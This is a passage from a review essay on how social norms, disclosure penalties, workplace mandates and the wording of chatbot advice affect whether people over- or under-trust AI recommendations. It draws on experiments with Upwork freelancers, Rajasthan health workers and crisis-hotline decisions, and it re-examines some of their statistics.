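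The choices in the other experiments are closer to reliance, but participants picked a forecaster once and received whatever its forecasts earned. A person using a chatbot usually reads each answer and can still reject it. A norm could therefore lead many more people to use a chatbot without changing how they treat its answers, or make regular users less careful without attracting new ones.

None of these experiments varied whether the advice was right. In the stories about blood tests, betting, flights and market reports, the chosen adviser always failed. The baseball forecasts were the same whoever supposedly made them, and the share-price algorithm was consistently the better choice. These experiments can therefore show that a norm made people more willing to use an AI, but not whether it corrected under-trust or caused over-trust.

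Survey evidence is also inconclusive. Zhu and colleagues asked 576 students about their use of AI and how normal it was among the people around them. Students who found AI effective, or who liked immediate results, reported depending on it more, and these links were stronger where AI use was more normal. But the measure of the norm combined how common AI use was with how acceptable it was. The researchers also surveyed students only once, so they can't rule out that students who depend heavily on AI seek out friends who do the same. Finally, the survey treated dependence as habitual use, and a habitual user could still reject every wrong answer.

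*Does More Advice Help?* comes closer to what is needed because its experiment on second opinions measured over-reliance and under-reliance separately. The more their peers disagreed with the AI, the less people relied on it. However, those peers gave their own view of each case, whereas a statistic such as "80% of people use an AI" is the same for every case and so doesn't help people spot an error.

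A suitable experiment would be fairly easy to run by adapting the design in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), in which participants judged an image, saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 85% of the time, and could then change their answer. Researchers could tell one group that most people had followed the AI, tell a second that few had, and tell a third nothing about what others did. They could count how often each group switched to right answers and to wrong ones. Under the threshold model, telling people that most others had followed the AI would increase both kinds of switch. If it increased only switches to right answers, the norm would have made people more discerning, perhaps by getting them to take the recommendation seriously enough to think about it.

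An organisation that encourages its staff to use an AI by announcing that most of them already do faces another problem. In three other studies, Bogard and Noah Goldstein found that people who notice an attempt to encourage a behaviour tend to infer that it is uncommon, since otherwise nobody would need to encourage it. This happened even when the encouragement consisted of favourable information about what others do. A health worker who receives a memo about her colleagues' enthusiasm for the chatbot may reasonably suspect that few of them use it.

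## When others approve or disapprove of using AI

A health worker may know that most of her colleagues use a chatbot and still not want her supervisor to see her using it. Disapproval, which the threshold model includes in the social cost *s*, can affect her even when AI use is common, but usually only if someone might find out. To separate the effect of disapproval from the effect of how common AI use is, researchers keep the work or the advice the same and change what other people know about the use of AI.

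### What people think of AI users

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four online experiments, which Dolan (2025) describes in *People who use AI may pay a social price*. In one, 497 people imagined doing a task at work with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to think them lazier, easier to replace, less competent and less diligent. They also said they would be less likely to tell anyone about it.

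Their expectations were realistic. When 1,215 other people read short descriptions of employees, they rated those who got help from AI as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than those who got help from a coworker or no help at all. The comparison with a coworker's help shows that people weren't only marking employees down for needing help. The penalty did not depend on the employee's age, gender or occupation.

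Reif and colleagues then had 801 people complete a visual task and report how often they used AI. Another 1,718 people acted as hiring managers and chose between candidates who used AI daily and candidates who never did, knowing that their pay would depend on how well the candidate had done the task. Managers who did not use AI tended to prefer non-users, while managers who used it often were more likely to prefer daily users.

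The penalty also appears in other settings. *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* showed 1,030 people made-up advertisements for family doctors. Participants rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour* (2026) found that people are less inclined to help colleagues who work with AI because they see them as dependent on it.

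In Reif and colleagues' experiments, participants gave their first impressions of strangers. Reif told Dolan that the penalty may be weaker when people already know the person they are judging, for example if someone long known for hard work starts using AI.

### Disclosure and exposure

Someone who uses AI also has to decide whether to say so. In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) studied how disclosing AI use affects trust in the person who discloses it, across tasks including writing, data analysis and art. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading, investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less.

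Trust fell even among people who used AI frequently, whereas frequent users in the hiring experiment tended to favour other users. The managers in that experiment were predicting performance, but a student may object to AI grading because grading is the professor's job, however well the AI does it.

In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, an article for the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann report that people lose more trust if others discover their AI use than if they disclose it. Someone who cares only about reputation may still do better by hiding it. If disclosure reduces trust by *D* and exposure reduces it by a larger amount *E*, hiding has the lower expected loss whenever the chance of exposure is below *D* ÷ *E*. For example, if exposure reduced trust by a third more than disclosure, hiding would have the lower expected loss whenever the chance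 of exposure was below 75%. Most people who use a chatbot for an email face a much smaller risk than that.

The wording of a disclosure may matter too. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared ways of telling news readers about AI use and found that only some of them reduced trust.

These experiments measure trust in a person, not reliance on an AI. Their findings give AI users a reason to avoid AI or hide their use of it, but do not show which they do.

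### When an evaluator can see the reliance

In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) measured the effect on reliance directly. He hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork, an online labour market, to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories such as bear, clock and truck. After each choice, the worker saw the recommendation of an AI that was right 85% of the time, and could switch to it if the two answers differed. A human resources specialist then scored the workers. About 30% received an offer to repeat the job at double the pay, and workers with higher scores were more likely to get one.

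The specialist saw only the final accuracy of a third of the workers. For the rest, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had been told to favour those likely to be most accurate at the same task with the same AI.

| | Reliance private | Reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
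| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| Correct before seeing the AI's answer | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Correct at the end | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who beat the AI's own accuracy | 24.7% | 18.5% |

Letting the specialist see how much they relied on the AI made workers follow its advice less and lowered their final accuracy by 2.7 percentage points, even though the specialist could also see their accuracy. These workers spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but the answers were no more accurate.

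Workers whose AI use was visible also became no better at telling good advice from bad. When workers switched, the AI was right about equally often in both groups, so visibility reduced how often they followed right and wrong recommendations by roughly the same proportion. Almog checked this by cancelling 14% of the private group's switches at random. That group's average gain from the AI fell from 23.8 to 20.4 points, almost the same as the visible group's 20.3.

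The threshold model predicts this pattern. Disapproval reduced over-trust and increased under-trust, and accuracy fell because the AI was right in at least two-thirds of the cases where it disagreed with a worker.

To find out what workers feared, Almog let them choose a quality to highlight in public feedback on their profiles. In the private group, 11.9% chose confidence in their own judgement, compared with 25.8% of workers who expected the feedback to show whether they had used more AI than average. Effort was the most popular choice in both groups. Almog had reminded the second group that heavy AI use might worry employers, which probably increased the difference, but the reminder did not mention confidence.

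Half of the workers whose reliance was visible were also reassured that the specialist knew of their strong record on Upwork, but they relied on the AI no more than the other half. Some said the praise had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI.

In an earlier experiment with the same images, Almog (2025) found that participants ignored more AI advice and performed worse because of how they might look to others, even though those impressions had no effect on their pay.

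In the Upwork experiment, the employer implied that a figure mattered by reporting it to an evaluator. This is a limitation because workers may have been responding partly to that hint rather than to any view they already had about AI. The result is still relevant to workplaces, which give similar hints whenever they track how staff use AI.

### Whether the disapproval is fair

Evaluators who mark AI users down might be making a reasonable inference about skill or effort. Almog asked 93 of the returning workers to score 20 profiles of other workers, each showing accuracy and AI reliance. Part of their pay depended on how accurately a worker they had rated highly would do the second job. An extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by 1 point, and an extra point of reliance lowered it by 0.36. Accepting three more recommendations therefore lowered a score slightly more than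 giving one more wrong answer did.

Almog's model shows how strongly such a penalty could distort decisions. A worker who wants the highest score should switch whenever

*p* < *κ* − *λ*,

where *p* is her confidence in her own answer, *κ* is the chance that the AI is right, and *λ* is the penalty for reliance measured in units of accuracy. Without a penalty, and with *κ* at 0.85, she should switch unless she is at least 85% sure of her answer. With a penalty of 0.36, she should keep any answer of which she is more than 49% sure. These numbers are only illustrative, because the AI was right less often when it disagreed with workers than it was overall.

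A worker's reliance on AI is some evidence of their skill without it. In the private group, 30.5 switches per 100 images raised accuracy by 23.8 points, or about 0.78 points per switch. At that rate, a worker who reached 80% accuracy with 20 switches would have scored about 64% alone, while one who needed 40 switches would have scored about 49%. An employer hiring for work without AI should prefer the first worker. But the evaluators were predicting accuracy with the same AI, and both workers had already scored 80% with it. Knowing their unaided skill could still improve the prediction a little, since accuracy in a single session is partly luck, but that hardly seems enough to justify such a large penalty.

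The same ambiguity affects judgements of identical work. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) had 1,026 engineers review the same code. Reviewers rated its author's competence 9% lower when they believed the author had used AI. Good code is weaker evidence of an engineer's skill if an AI helped to write it, so some reduction may be fair. The larger penalty that reviewers gave women and older engineers is harder to defend.

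Judgements of AI users also depend on the task. In the last of Reif and colleagues' experiments, 1,006 people judged candidates for a manual job, such as writing notes by hand, or a digital one, such as sending personalised emails. The penalty disappeared for the digital job, where people thought AI users slightly better suited than non-users. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes research by Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025) in which people had little criticism of using AI for code or schedules, but thought that those who used it for social tasks cared less. The recipient of a personal message can fairly complain if it was meant to show effort that the sender didn't make.

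In the hiring experiment, managers who used AI and managers who did not chose between similar candidates for the same task, with the same incentive to choose well. Yet one group tended to favor candidates who used AI, and the other tended to favor those who did not. AI use can't have been both a good and a bad sign of performance on that task, so at least one group was probably judging candidates by its own habits.

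An evaluator may be right that a worker who relies heavily on AI is less skilled. But once workers know that this reliance counts against them, they try to look more skilled by rejecting good advice, which harms whoever needed the right answer, such as a patient.

### Hidden use and pluralistic ignorance

People who expect disapproval have a reason to hide their AI use, and this can distort what everyone believes about the norm. If 60% of an office uses AI but half of the users hide it, colleagues see only 30% using it and may conclude that most people don't. Because people tend to infer approval from how common a behavior is, they may also conclude that most colleagues disapprove, and so hide their own use.

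Psychologists call one version of this pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately hold one view but wrongly believe that most of the others hold a different one. The classic example comes from surveys at Princeton by Prentice and Miller (1993), summarised in *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026). Students rated themselves less comfortable with drinking on campus than they believed the average student was. In a survey of 94 students about a ban on beer kegs, those who thought their view was unusual were less willing to act on it and felt more alienated from the university.

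Pluralistic ignorance about AI would mean that people privately accept its use but think others object. Underestimating how many people use AI is a different error, though it could lead to this one. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) found evidence that people underestimate how many others use chatbots to help write messages. On average, participants thought 42.4% of Americans used them this way, which was below the study's own estimate, and they thought their friends, relatives and close colleagues used them even less. This use is easy to miss because a message rarely shows who or what drafted it.

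Coursework shows the opposite pattern. Ling, Kale and Imas surveyed 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago for *Underreporting of AI Use*. According to The Hechinger Report, 60% said they used AI, while 90% believed the average student did. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas says students most often reported using AI no more than one day a week themselves, but estimated that a typical friend used it four to five days a week.

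The researchers attribute the gap mainly to social desirability bias, people's tendency to give answers that make them look good. If so, the true figure is closer to 90%. They showed the results to a second group of 98 undergraduates, who mostly attributed the gap to shame, such as fear of seeming lazy or unable to do the work. Others thought that a visible minority of heavy users made AI look more popular than it was. These are students' opinions about other students, so they don't show which explanation is right.

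The wording of the question may also explain part of the gap between 60% and 90%. If 60% of students use AI, then the average student uses it, so 90% of people could correctly say that the average student does. Students at the elite college surveyed in *Generative AI in Higher Education* instead estimated the percentage of their peers who used AI, which avoids this problem. Their average guess was less than four points above the 61.6% who reported using it. The difference in reported days of use at Chicago is better evidence of under-reporting, although a few very heavy users could account for some of that difference.

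Another way to measure hidden behaviour is a list experiment, which Nguyen and Goto (2024) used in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* to study cheating with AI among Vietnamese undergraduates. Typically, one group sees a list of harmless activities and another sees the same list plus a sensitive one. Participants report only how many activities apply to them, so nobody admits to any particular one, and the difference between the groups' averages gives the share who did the sensitive thing. *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of such methods, warns that they can confuse people or make a question seem more sensitive.

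Almog's workers expected evaluators to penalise reliance on AI, and most of them did penalise it when they became evaluators themselves. Reif and colleagues also found that the penalty people expected was real. Neither case looks like pluralistic ignorance. Telling people what others really think would help if they overestimated disapproval, but here it could make them even more cautious.

Disapproval may fade as more people use AI. Imas expects students' shame about using it to be fairly short-lived, as it was with calculators and Wikipedia, and the preferences of the managers in Reif and colleagues' study also support this possibility. However, Schilke and Reimann found a penalty among frequent users, and younger people penalised the doctors who used AI more strongly than older people did. If approval does grow, people who still hide their use could sustain an outdated norm, which would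 make pluralistic ignorance more likely.

### Where use and approval diverge

Universities are the clearest example of a behaviour being common without being generally approved. *Students still think they write better than GenAI, but not equally* (Henricksen and Gallagher, 2026) reports that 84% of surveyed students used generative AI at least once a week. Yet Imas describes some lecturers encouraging its use and others threatening harsh consequences.

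Students say they would use AI less if it were banned. In the survey at the elite college, stated use was 39.1 percentage points lower under a ban. The paper cites a similar study by Carvajal and colleagues (2024), in which each student considered only one policy and stated use was 28.9 points lower. Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* reports a survey of more than 6,000 students at British universities. In it, 67% of AI users said they would not use AI in an assessment if told not to, while 5.2% of habitual users admitted to using it against instructions most of the time or always.

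A ban combines disapproval with the threat of punishment, so these figures overstate what disapproval alone would do. They are also self-reported, and a ban gives students another reason to hide their use, so some of the apparent fall may be due to underreporting.

The reverse can happen in workplaces, with official approval ahead of use. IT Brew's *Most companies are requiring employees to use AI* (2026) cites a survey in which 58% of 1,295 companies required at least some employees to use AI tools. A worker in such a company may have an employer who wants her to use AI and colleagues who think less of her when she does.

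The evidence on approval in medicine comes only from ratings of imaginary doctors. Most settings have counts of people who use AI but no matching counts of people who approve of it, so we cannot yet say how much use and approval differ.

### When employers expect AI use

Employers can reward AI use as well as require it. According to IT Brew, a leaked memo showed that the consulting firm Accenture had linked AI use to eligibility for promotion. Imas notes that such pressure could reverse the bias in surveys, leading employees to overstate their AI use.

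Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a strict version of this policy in *When Less Is More*. A Chinese medical-device company built an AI assistant for roughly 5,000 employees, but only 14.8% tried it in the first month. The company then required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month. Employees who missed the target received a warning, and those who missed it repeatedly were fined 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

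Another 31.2% of employees used the assistant for the first time in the next month, and 9.1% in the month after. The queries show that much of this use was for appearances. About 31% of queries were exact repeats or had nothing to do with work, activity surged before each monthly deadline, and 12% of active employees stopped at exactly 200 queries.

Three months later the company halved the target, but its branches made the change at different times, so Gong and colleagues could compare branches that had switched with branches that had not. The lower target reduced use by 29 queries per employee per month, or 30%, and about 90% of that drop was in repeated or off-task queries. Monthly sales among sales staff rose by 7%. Branches that switched early may have differed from the others in ways other than timing, though sales had followed similar trends in both groups before the change.

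These results show that a quota can produce a lot of pointless use, but not that it produces over-trust. An employee who repeats a question to reach 200 may never read the answer. Sales could have risen simply because staff no longer spent time filling the quota. To measure uncritical acceptance, Gong and colleagues would have needed to know which answers were wrong and whether employees acted on them.

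Almog's model predicts over-trust when an employer rewards reliance itself. The penalty *λ* then becomes negative, which raises the threshold above *κ*. Workers switch to the AI's answer even when their own is more likely to be right, which also lowers accuracy. His experiment tested only visible reliance that workers expected an evaluator to dislike, so the over-trust prediction remains untested.

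Reports from other companies also describe wasted effort more than misplaced trust. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) quotes a Washington Post article on research co-written by Arvind Karunakaran of Stanford, which found that mandates may raise productivity at first, but employees later tend to feel devalued and look for ways to "mindlessly check the box". Human Resources Director's *Amazon’s failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026) draws a similar lesson from Amazon's attempt to rank AI use by tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. According to The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026), rising costs are also leading employers to change their incentives.

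### Norms of checking

An organisation could approve of AI use provided that people check the answers. A hospital might require staff to compare a chatbot's advice with the official schedule, or a professional body might hold its members responsible for errors in AI-written work. Either rule would be an injunctive norm in favour of checking.

There is little direct evidence that stating such a rule reduces over-trust or under-trust. *The New Calculator?* (2025) reports interviews with university teaching staff about whether they double-checked AI answers and whether unspoken rules had formed around these tools. Such interviews can reveal that a norm exists, but testing whether stating it helps would require giving the rule to some people at random and counting the right and wrong AI answers they accept.

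Almog's experiment suggests that observation alone is not enough to make workers check AI advice carefully. The specialist could see how often workers switched to the AI's answer but not how often they were right to, so workers could make a better impression by switching less. They would have a reason to look at the images again if an evaluator saw how many wrong and how many right recommendations each of them had rejected.

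If an employer enforces a checking rule by counting the boxes employees tick to confirm they have verified an answer, employees can tick them without looking, just as those at the medical-device company repeated queries to reach 200. Planting a few known errors among the AI's answers and recording who notices them would be harder to game.

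## Norm wording inside the AI's own advice

An AI's answer can recommend something and also mention that other people do it or that an authority requires it. Such wording appears in ordinary answers. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) examined passages that human raters had marked as influential in 28 AI answers about religion. Seventeen of the answers appealed to authority and nine to what other people do. The sample is too small to show how common such wording is, but it gives a reason to test whether the wording changes how people treat the advice. Wadhwa and colleagues ran the most direct test so far.

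### Four versions of the same advice

In August 2024, Arpita Wadhwa met 61 community health workers one at a time in rural Rajasthan. These workers, known in India as ASHAs (Accredited Social Health Activists), were all women. They had done the job for 15 years on average, and none had used a chatbot built on a large language model. Each looked at mock-ups of WhatsApp conversations with chatbots that had different names, pictures and ways of putting things. The answers about when to give the BCG vaccine began like this:

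- Neutral, with a picture of a robot: "The BCG vaccine should be given at birth."
- Peer statistics, with a picture of a group of ASHAs: "84% ASHAs in your block give BCG at birth" (a block is a local administrative area).
- Peer story, with a picture of one ASHA: "Radhika, an ASHA in your area, said BCG should be given at birth".
- Authority, with the health department's emblem: "As per Health Department guidelines, BCG must be given at birth".

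All four answers added that a child who missed the dose could still have it up to the age of one.

The researchers also wrote wrong answers. In one question, a mother wants to give birth in a health facility but her family resists. The right advice was to keep counselling the family, and the wrong advice was to stop. The peer-statistics version included a claim that 81% of ASHAs in the block did what the advice recommended, whether it was right or wrong. The authority version attributed the advice to Rajasthan Health Department guidelines in both cases. Because the norm always supported the advice, its presence alone did not indicate whether the advice was right.

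Half of the questions were clear, with answers settled by official protocols. The other half were ambiguous. The official training guides also gave correct answers to these, but the answers can be hard to carry out in a village, for example when a family refuses. The four wordings, two kinds of question, and right or wrong advice made 16 combinations. Judging all of them would have tired the workers, so each judged four answers, two on clear questions and two on ambiguous ones, and said whether she would follow the advice.

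### What the workers followed

The paper gives percentages, and the counts in the table are the whole numbers that fit them.

| Question | Wording | Wrong advice followed (over-trust) | Right advice followed | Calibrated trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Neutral | 10 of 18 (55.6%) | 9 of 11 (81.8%) | 0.26 |
| Clear | Peer statistics | 8 of 14 (57.1%) | 13 of 15 (86.7%) | 0.30 |
| Clear | Peer story | 18 of 20 (90.0%) | 9 of 12 (75.0%) | −0.15 |
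| Clear | Authority | 1 of 11 (9.1%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 0.81 |
| Ambiguous | Neutral | 8 of 15 (53.3%) | 12 of 14 (85.7%) | 0.32 |
| Ambiguous | Peer statistics | 12 of 15 (80.0%) | 10 of 14 (71.4%) | −0.09 |
| Ambiguous | Peer story | 16 of 16 (100%) | 15 of 16 (93.8%) | −0.06 |
| Ambiguous | Authority | 1 of 14 (7.1%) | 16 of 18 (88.9%) | 0.82 |

With the authority wording, workers accepted nearly all the right advice and rejected nearly all the wrong advice. With the peer story, they accepted almost all the advice, right or wrong. Peer statistics made no visible difference on clear questions and seemed to do some harm on ambiguous ones.

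The workers' preferences were almost the opposite. Each worker compared two pairs of chatbots and chose one from each, so each chatbot appeared in 61 comparisons. The peer-story chatbot won 53 of them, the peer-statistics chatbot 36, the neutral one 22 and the authority one 11. In interviews, workers said that the story felt like talking to a colleague who would not judge them. One recalled that she stopped asking about her mistakes after her supervisor scolded her in front of 15 other ASHAs for typing 1,000 vials instead of 100. Workers found the authority chatbot strict and long-winded. A developer who chose the wording users liked best would have chosen the peer story, which led workers to accept the most wrong advice.

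The ranking is less consistent than the totals suggest. Peer statistics beat the neutral wording in all 20 comparisons, and the neutral wording beat authority in all 19, yet peer statistics beat authority in only 13 of 22. Some workers evidently saw some merit in the authority wording when the alternative was a peer statistic.

### How firm the numbers are

Each over-trust percentage rests on between 11 and 20 answers. If one more worker had followed the authority chatbot's wrong advice on a clear question, the figure would have been 18.2% instead of 9.1%. The 95% interval around 1 of 11 runs from about 0.2% to 41%. Combining the two kinds of question gives steadier estimates:

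| Wording | Wrong advice followed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 18 of 33 (55%) | 36% to 72% |
| Peer statistics | 20 of 29 (69%) | 49% to 85% |
| Peer story | 34 of 36 (94%) | 81% to 99% |
| Authority | 2 of 25 (8%) | 1% to 26% |

The peer story and the authority wording both differ from the neutral wording by far more than chance would explain. The gap for peer statistics is 14 percentage points, which could be due to chance. A real gap of that size would be large by the standards of norm messages in health trials, but with about 30 answers per wording, a gap would have to be about 35 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. We therefore can't tell from this study whether peer statistics increase over-trust.

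The paper's statistical tests for the ambiguous questions appear to contain a copying error. The regression coefficients for the peer story (1.97) and the authority wording (−2.53), and their standard errors, are identical for clear and ambiguous questions, but they match only the counts for the clear questions. An ordinary regression could not produce 1.97 for the ambiguous questions, because workers followed all 16 wrong answers given with the peer story, which makes the odds of following infinite. A simple recalculation from the counts still supports both differences. A gap as large as the peer story's (16 of 16 against 8 of 15) would occur by chance about twice in a thousand experiments, and one as large as the authority wording's (1 of 14 against 8 of 15) about once in seventy. The paper also reports that peer statistics significantly worsened calibrated trust on ambiguous questions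 (p = 0.045), but this finding is weaker than reported, because the p-value calculated from the counts is nearer 0.1 if the answers are treated as independent.

The researchers also drew the questions at random without balancing them exactly across the chatbots, and there were only five questions of each kind. On clear questions, the authority chatbot gave 21 right answers and 11 wrong ones, while the story chatbot gave 12 right and 20 wrong. If a few of those 11 wrong answers contained obvious mistakes, the authority wording would look more protective than it is. This explanation is less likely because a separate set of ambiguous questions produced nearly the same result. The counts also add up to 58 judgements for two of the chatbots and 64 for the other two, although the design as described should give 61 for each.

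It is also unclear whether the ambiguous questions made the workers less sure. With neutral wording, they followed 53% of the wrong advice on ambiguous questions and 56% on clear ones. Over all four wordings, calibrated trust fell only from 0.26 on clear questions to 0.24 on ambiguous ones. That drop is too small to support Wadhwa and colleagues' conclusion that ambiguity weakened workers' ability to tell right advice from wrong.

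Finally, the workers read single, fixed answers and could not ask a follow-up question, look something up or find out later whether the advice had been right. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that norms may work better in conversation than in posters and text messages, where their average effect is close to zero, but a study of fixed answers can't show this. Effects on a first impression might also fade. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who learned the correct answer after each round took only a few rounds to match their reliance on an AI to its accuracy. Health workers seldom get feedback that quickly, so a misleading first impression could last.

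### Which norms the study tested

Wadhwa and colleagues call the official voice an injunctive norm, but no version told the workers what most of their coworkers approved of. The study therefore provides no evidence about approval among peers.

The peer story resembles a tip from a named or nearby colleague more than a descriptive or injunctive norm, because it presents one colleague rather than a majority. Its wording also changed between questions. Radhika gave her opinion about when to vaccinate, whereas the ASHA in the story about the reluctant family described what she had done. Only the peer statistics state a descriptive norm in the usual sense, and theirs was the only wording whose effect was indistinguishable from zero in the study.

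### Why the official voice may have helped

Workers followed far less of the authority chatbot's wrong advice than of the neutral chatbot's, so the official wording did not make them more obedient. This was true even though they gave their answers face to face to an outside researcher and might have been reluctant to reject what looked like a government instruction.

Wadhwa and colleagues propose that the bureaucratic tone interrupted the workers' routine and made them think. One worker said that "when it came in that official style I slowed down and compared". Others said they accepted the friendly version without stopping to consider it. The researchers did not time the workers, so the only evidence for slower reading is what some workers said afterwards. Such accounts can be unreliable. Nolan and colleagues found that Californians underrated how much other people's behaviour influenced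 their own.

A claim about guidelines may also be easier to check. The researchers took the correct answers from the government's own training material. A worker who reads that the guidelines require her to stop counselling a reluctant family can compare this with her training and see that it is false. She has no such way to check whether 81% of the ASHAs in her block give up, which may even be true. The authority wording referred to the same standard that the researchers used to mark the answers. It led workers to consider what the Health Department says rather than what to do, and they had years of practice at that.

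On this account, some of the over-trust in the other conditions is more reasonable than it looks. A worker who knows that a family is hostile may think it sensible to stop pressing them, whatever the manual requires. Wadhwa et al. similarly argue of the peer story that trusting colleagues usually serves a worker well, because they often know better than distant officials which advice families will accept. But a chatbot can sound like a colleague without having a colleague's knowledge or having to answer for the result.

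The worker who slowed down and compared supports both explanations, since she already knew the right answer and could check the advice against it. An experiment could separate them by varying tone and source independently. One chatbot would cite the guidelines in friendly language, and a second would report peer statistics in the style of a government circular. The second should protect people if tone matters, while the first should protect them as well as the official chatbot did if the source matters.

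The difference matters to anyone who cannot check the claim. If official wording works by prompting workers to compare advice with their training, it should stop working when a guideline is new or a worker has had little training, and it might then make false advice more convincing. Most of the workers in the study were veterans. One newcomer, who met other ASHAs only once a month, said she found it easier to go by departmental guidelines until she knew them better. People in her position are the most likely to need a chatbot, and they are also the least able to notice when it misquotes the rules.

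### A colleague's story against a figure

A story giving one worker's opinion led to more over-trust than statistics about 84% of a block's workers (34 of 36 against 20 of 29), a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. If people weighed norms purely as evidence, the statistics should have counted for more.

The interviews suggest that workers treated the story as information. One had never heard the false claim that a child who misses the measles-rubella vaccine at nine months should not get it later. Because another ASHA from her health centre had apparently said so, she supposed it was "some new update" she had missed. Another worker said that a colleague who works in the same sort of village must know what happens there. Both reasoned about what the colleague knew, which is informational influence, although a statistic about the whole block should have had the same effect.

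Comfort may explain some of the difference. Wadhwa and colleagues argue that the familiar tone reduced the doubts that uncertainty would normally raise. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people who used a chatbot to search for information, reported results consistent with this. People who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot's answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Familiarity was also associated with lower accuracy when the answer was wrong. These are only associations, though, and the story chatbot was familiar in more than its tone, because it named a person nearby whom the worker could imagine meeting.

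Stories may not be the most persuasive approach in other settings. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with AI systems, most of which were told to persuade them using one of eight strategies. Telling the AI to focus on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling, another of the eight strategies, changed opinions less than information did. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, a commentary on such research, also describes social influence and testimonials as less effective than evidence.

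The differences between political persuasion and medical advice could explain this. A voter learns little about tax policy from a stranger's story, whereas a colleague's experience is relevant to handling a family in the next village. The political experiments also measured changes of opinion, not whether people accepted true claims and rejected false ones. In those experiments, evidence-heavy wording was less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

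In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) gave professionals a more concrete form of peer statistics. They asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose drug and fluid doses for patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. For some patients the doctors saw the doses that other doctors had prescribed, and for others an AI's suggestion. Fluid doses differed from those chosen without help by an average of 70 millilitres an hour after the doctors saw their colleagues' doses and 90 after they saw the AI's. Only the AI's effect was statistically significant. The gap between 70 and 90 is small and the two sources suggested different doses, so the result doesn't show that doctors trust an AI more than their peers. There is also no agreed right dose for these patients, so the experiment can't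 measure over-trust. Still, the results give no sign that figures about colleagues influence professionals especially strongly.

### Recommendations and risk flags

Another experiment on the wording of AI advice uses the word "descriptive" in a different sense. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) showed 438 clinicians and 516 other people summaries of calls to an imaginary crisis hotline. Each call concerned a man in a mental health emergency, and participants chose between sending medical help and sending the police. They were supposed to call the police only if they thought he might become violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described him as African-American or Caucasian, and whether it identified him as Muslim.

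One group decided without AI. The others got advice from a language model that was either unbiased or biased towards sending the police to African-American and Muslim men. The advice was either a prescriptive recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or a descriptive flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence").

The flag describes a risk, not what other people do, so it is not a descriptive norm. The recommendation is not an injunctive norm either, because it conveys only the model's output, not any group's approval. The experiment is relevant to norms because it tests whether a directive style is enough to make people follow bad advice.

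Without AI, participants showed no detectable bias. When the biased model gave recommendations, clinicians had about 1.5 times the odds of calling the police if the man was African-American or Muslim, and other participants had 1.5 to 1.7 times the odds. When the biased model gave flags, neither group showed a detectable bias. The next table shows how much the AI's advice itself multiplied the odds of calling the police.

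| Style of advice | Model | Clinicians | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Unbiased | 2.74 | 2.87 |
| Recommendation | Biased | 2.82 | 3.82 |
| Flag | Unbiased | 1.57 | 1.18 |
| Flag | Biased | 0.87 | 0.99 |

Adam and colleagues recommend flags because they leave people room to correct the model's mistakes. But the flags also weakened the influence of the unbiased model, and among non-clinicians they had no reliable influence. People who ignore an AI avoid its bias but also lose any help it offers. Clinicians responded to the unbiased model's flags and not to the biased model's, which could mean that they told the two apart, but that difference is of borderline significance. Because the calls had no verified right answers, the experiment measured bias and not accuracy. The format also differed, since the recommendation appeared for every call while a flag appeared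 only when the model predicted violence.

Here the more directive wording misled people, whereas the directive wording in Rajasthan protected the ASHAs. This makes it less likely that a commanding tone made the ASHAs careful. The hotline recommendation cited only the model, so participants, unlike the ASHAs, had no rulebook to compare it with. A direct comparison would need the same people and the same task, but the two results are what one would expect if how well a claim protects readers depends on whether they can check it.

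### Obeying a rule set by an AI

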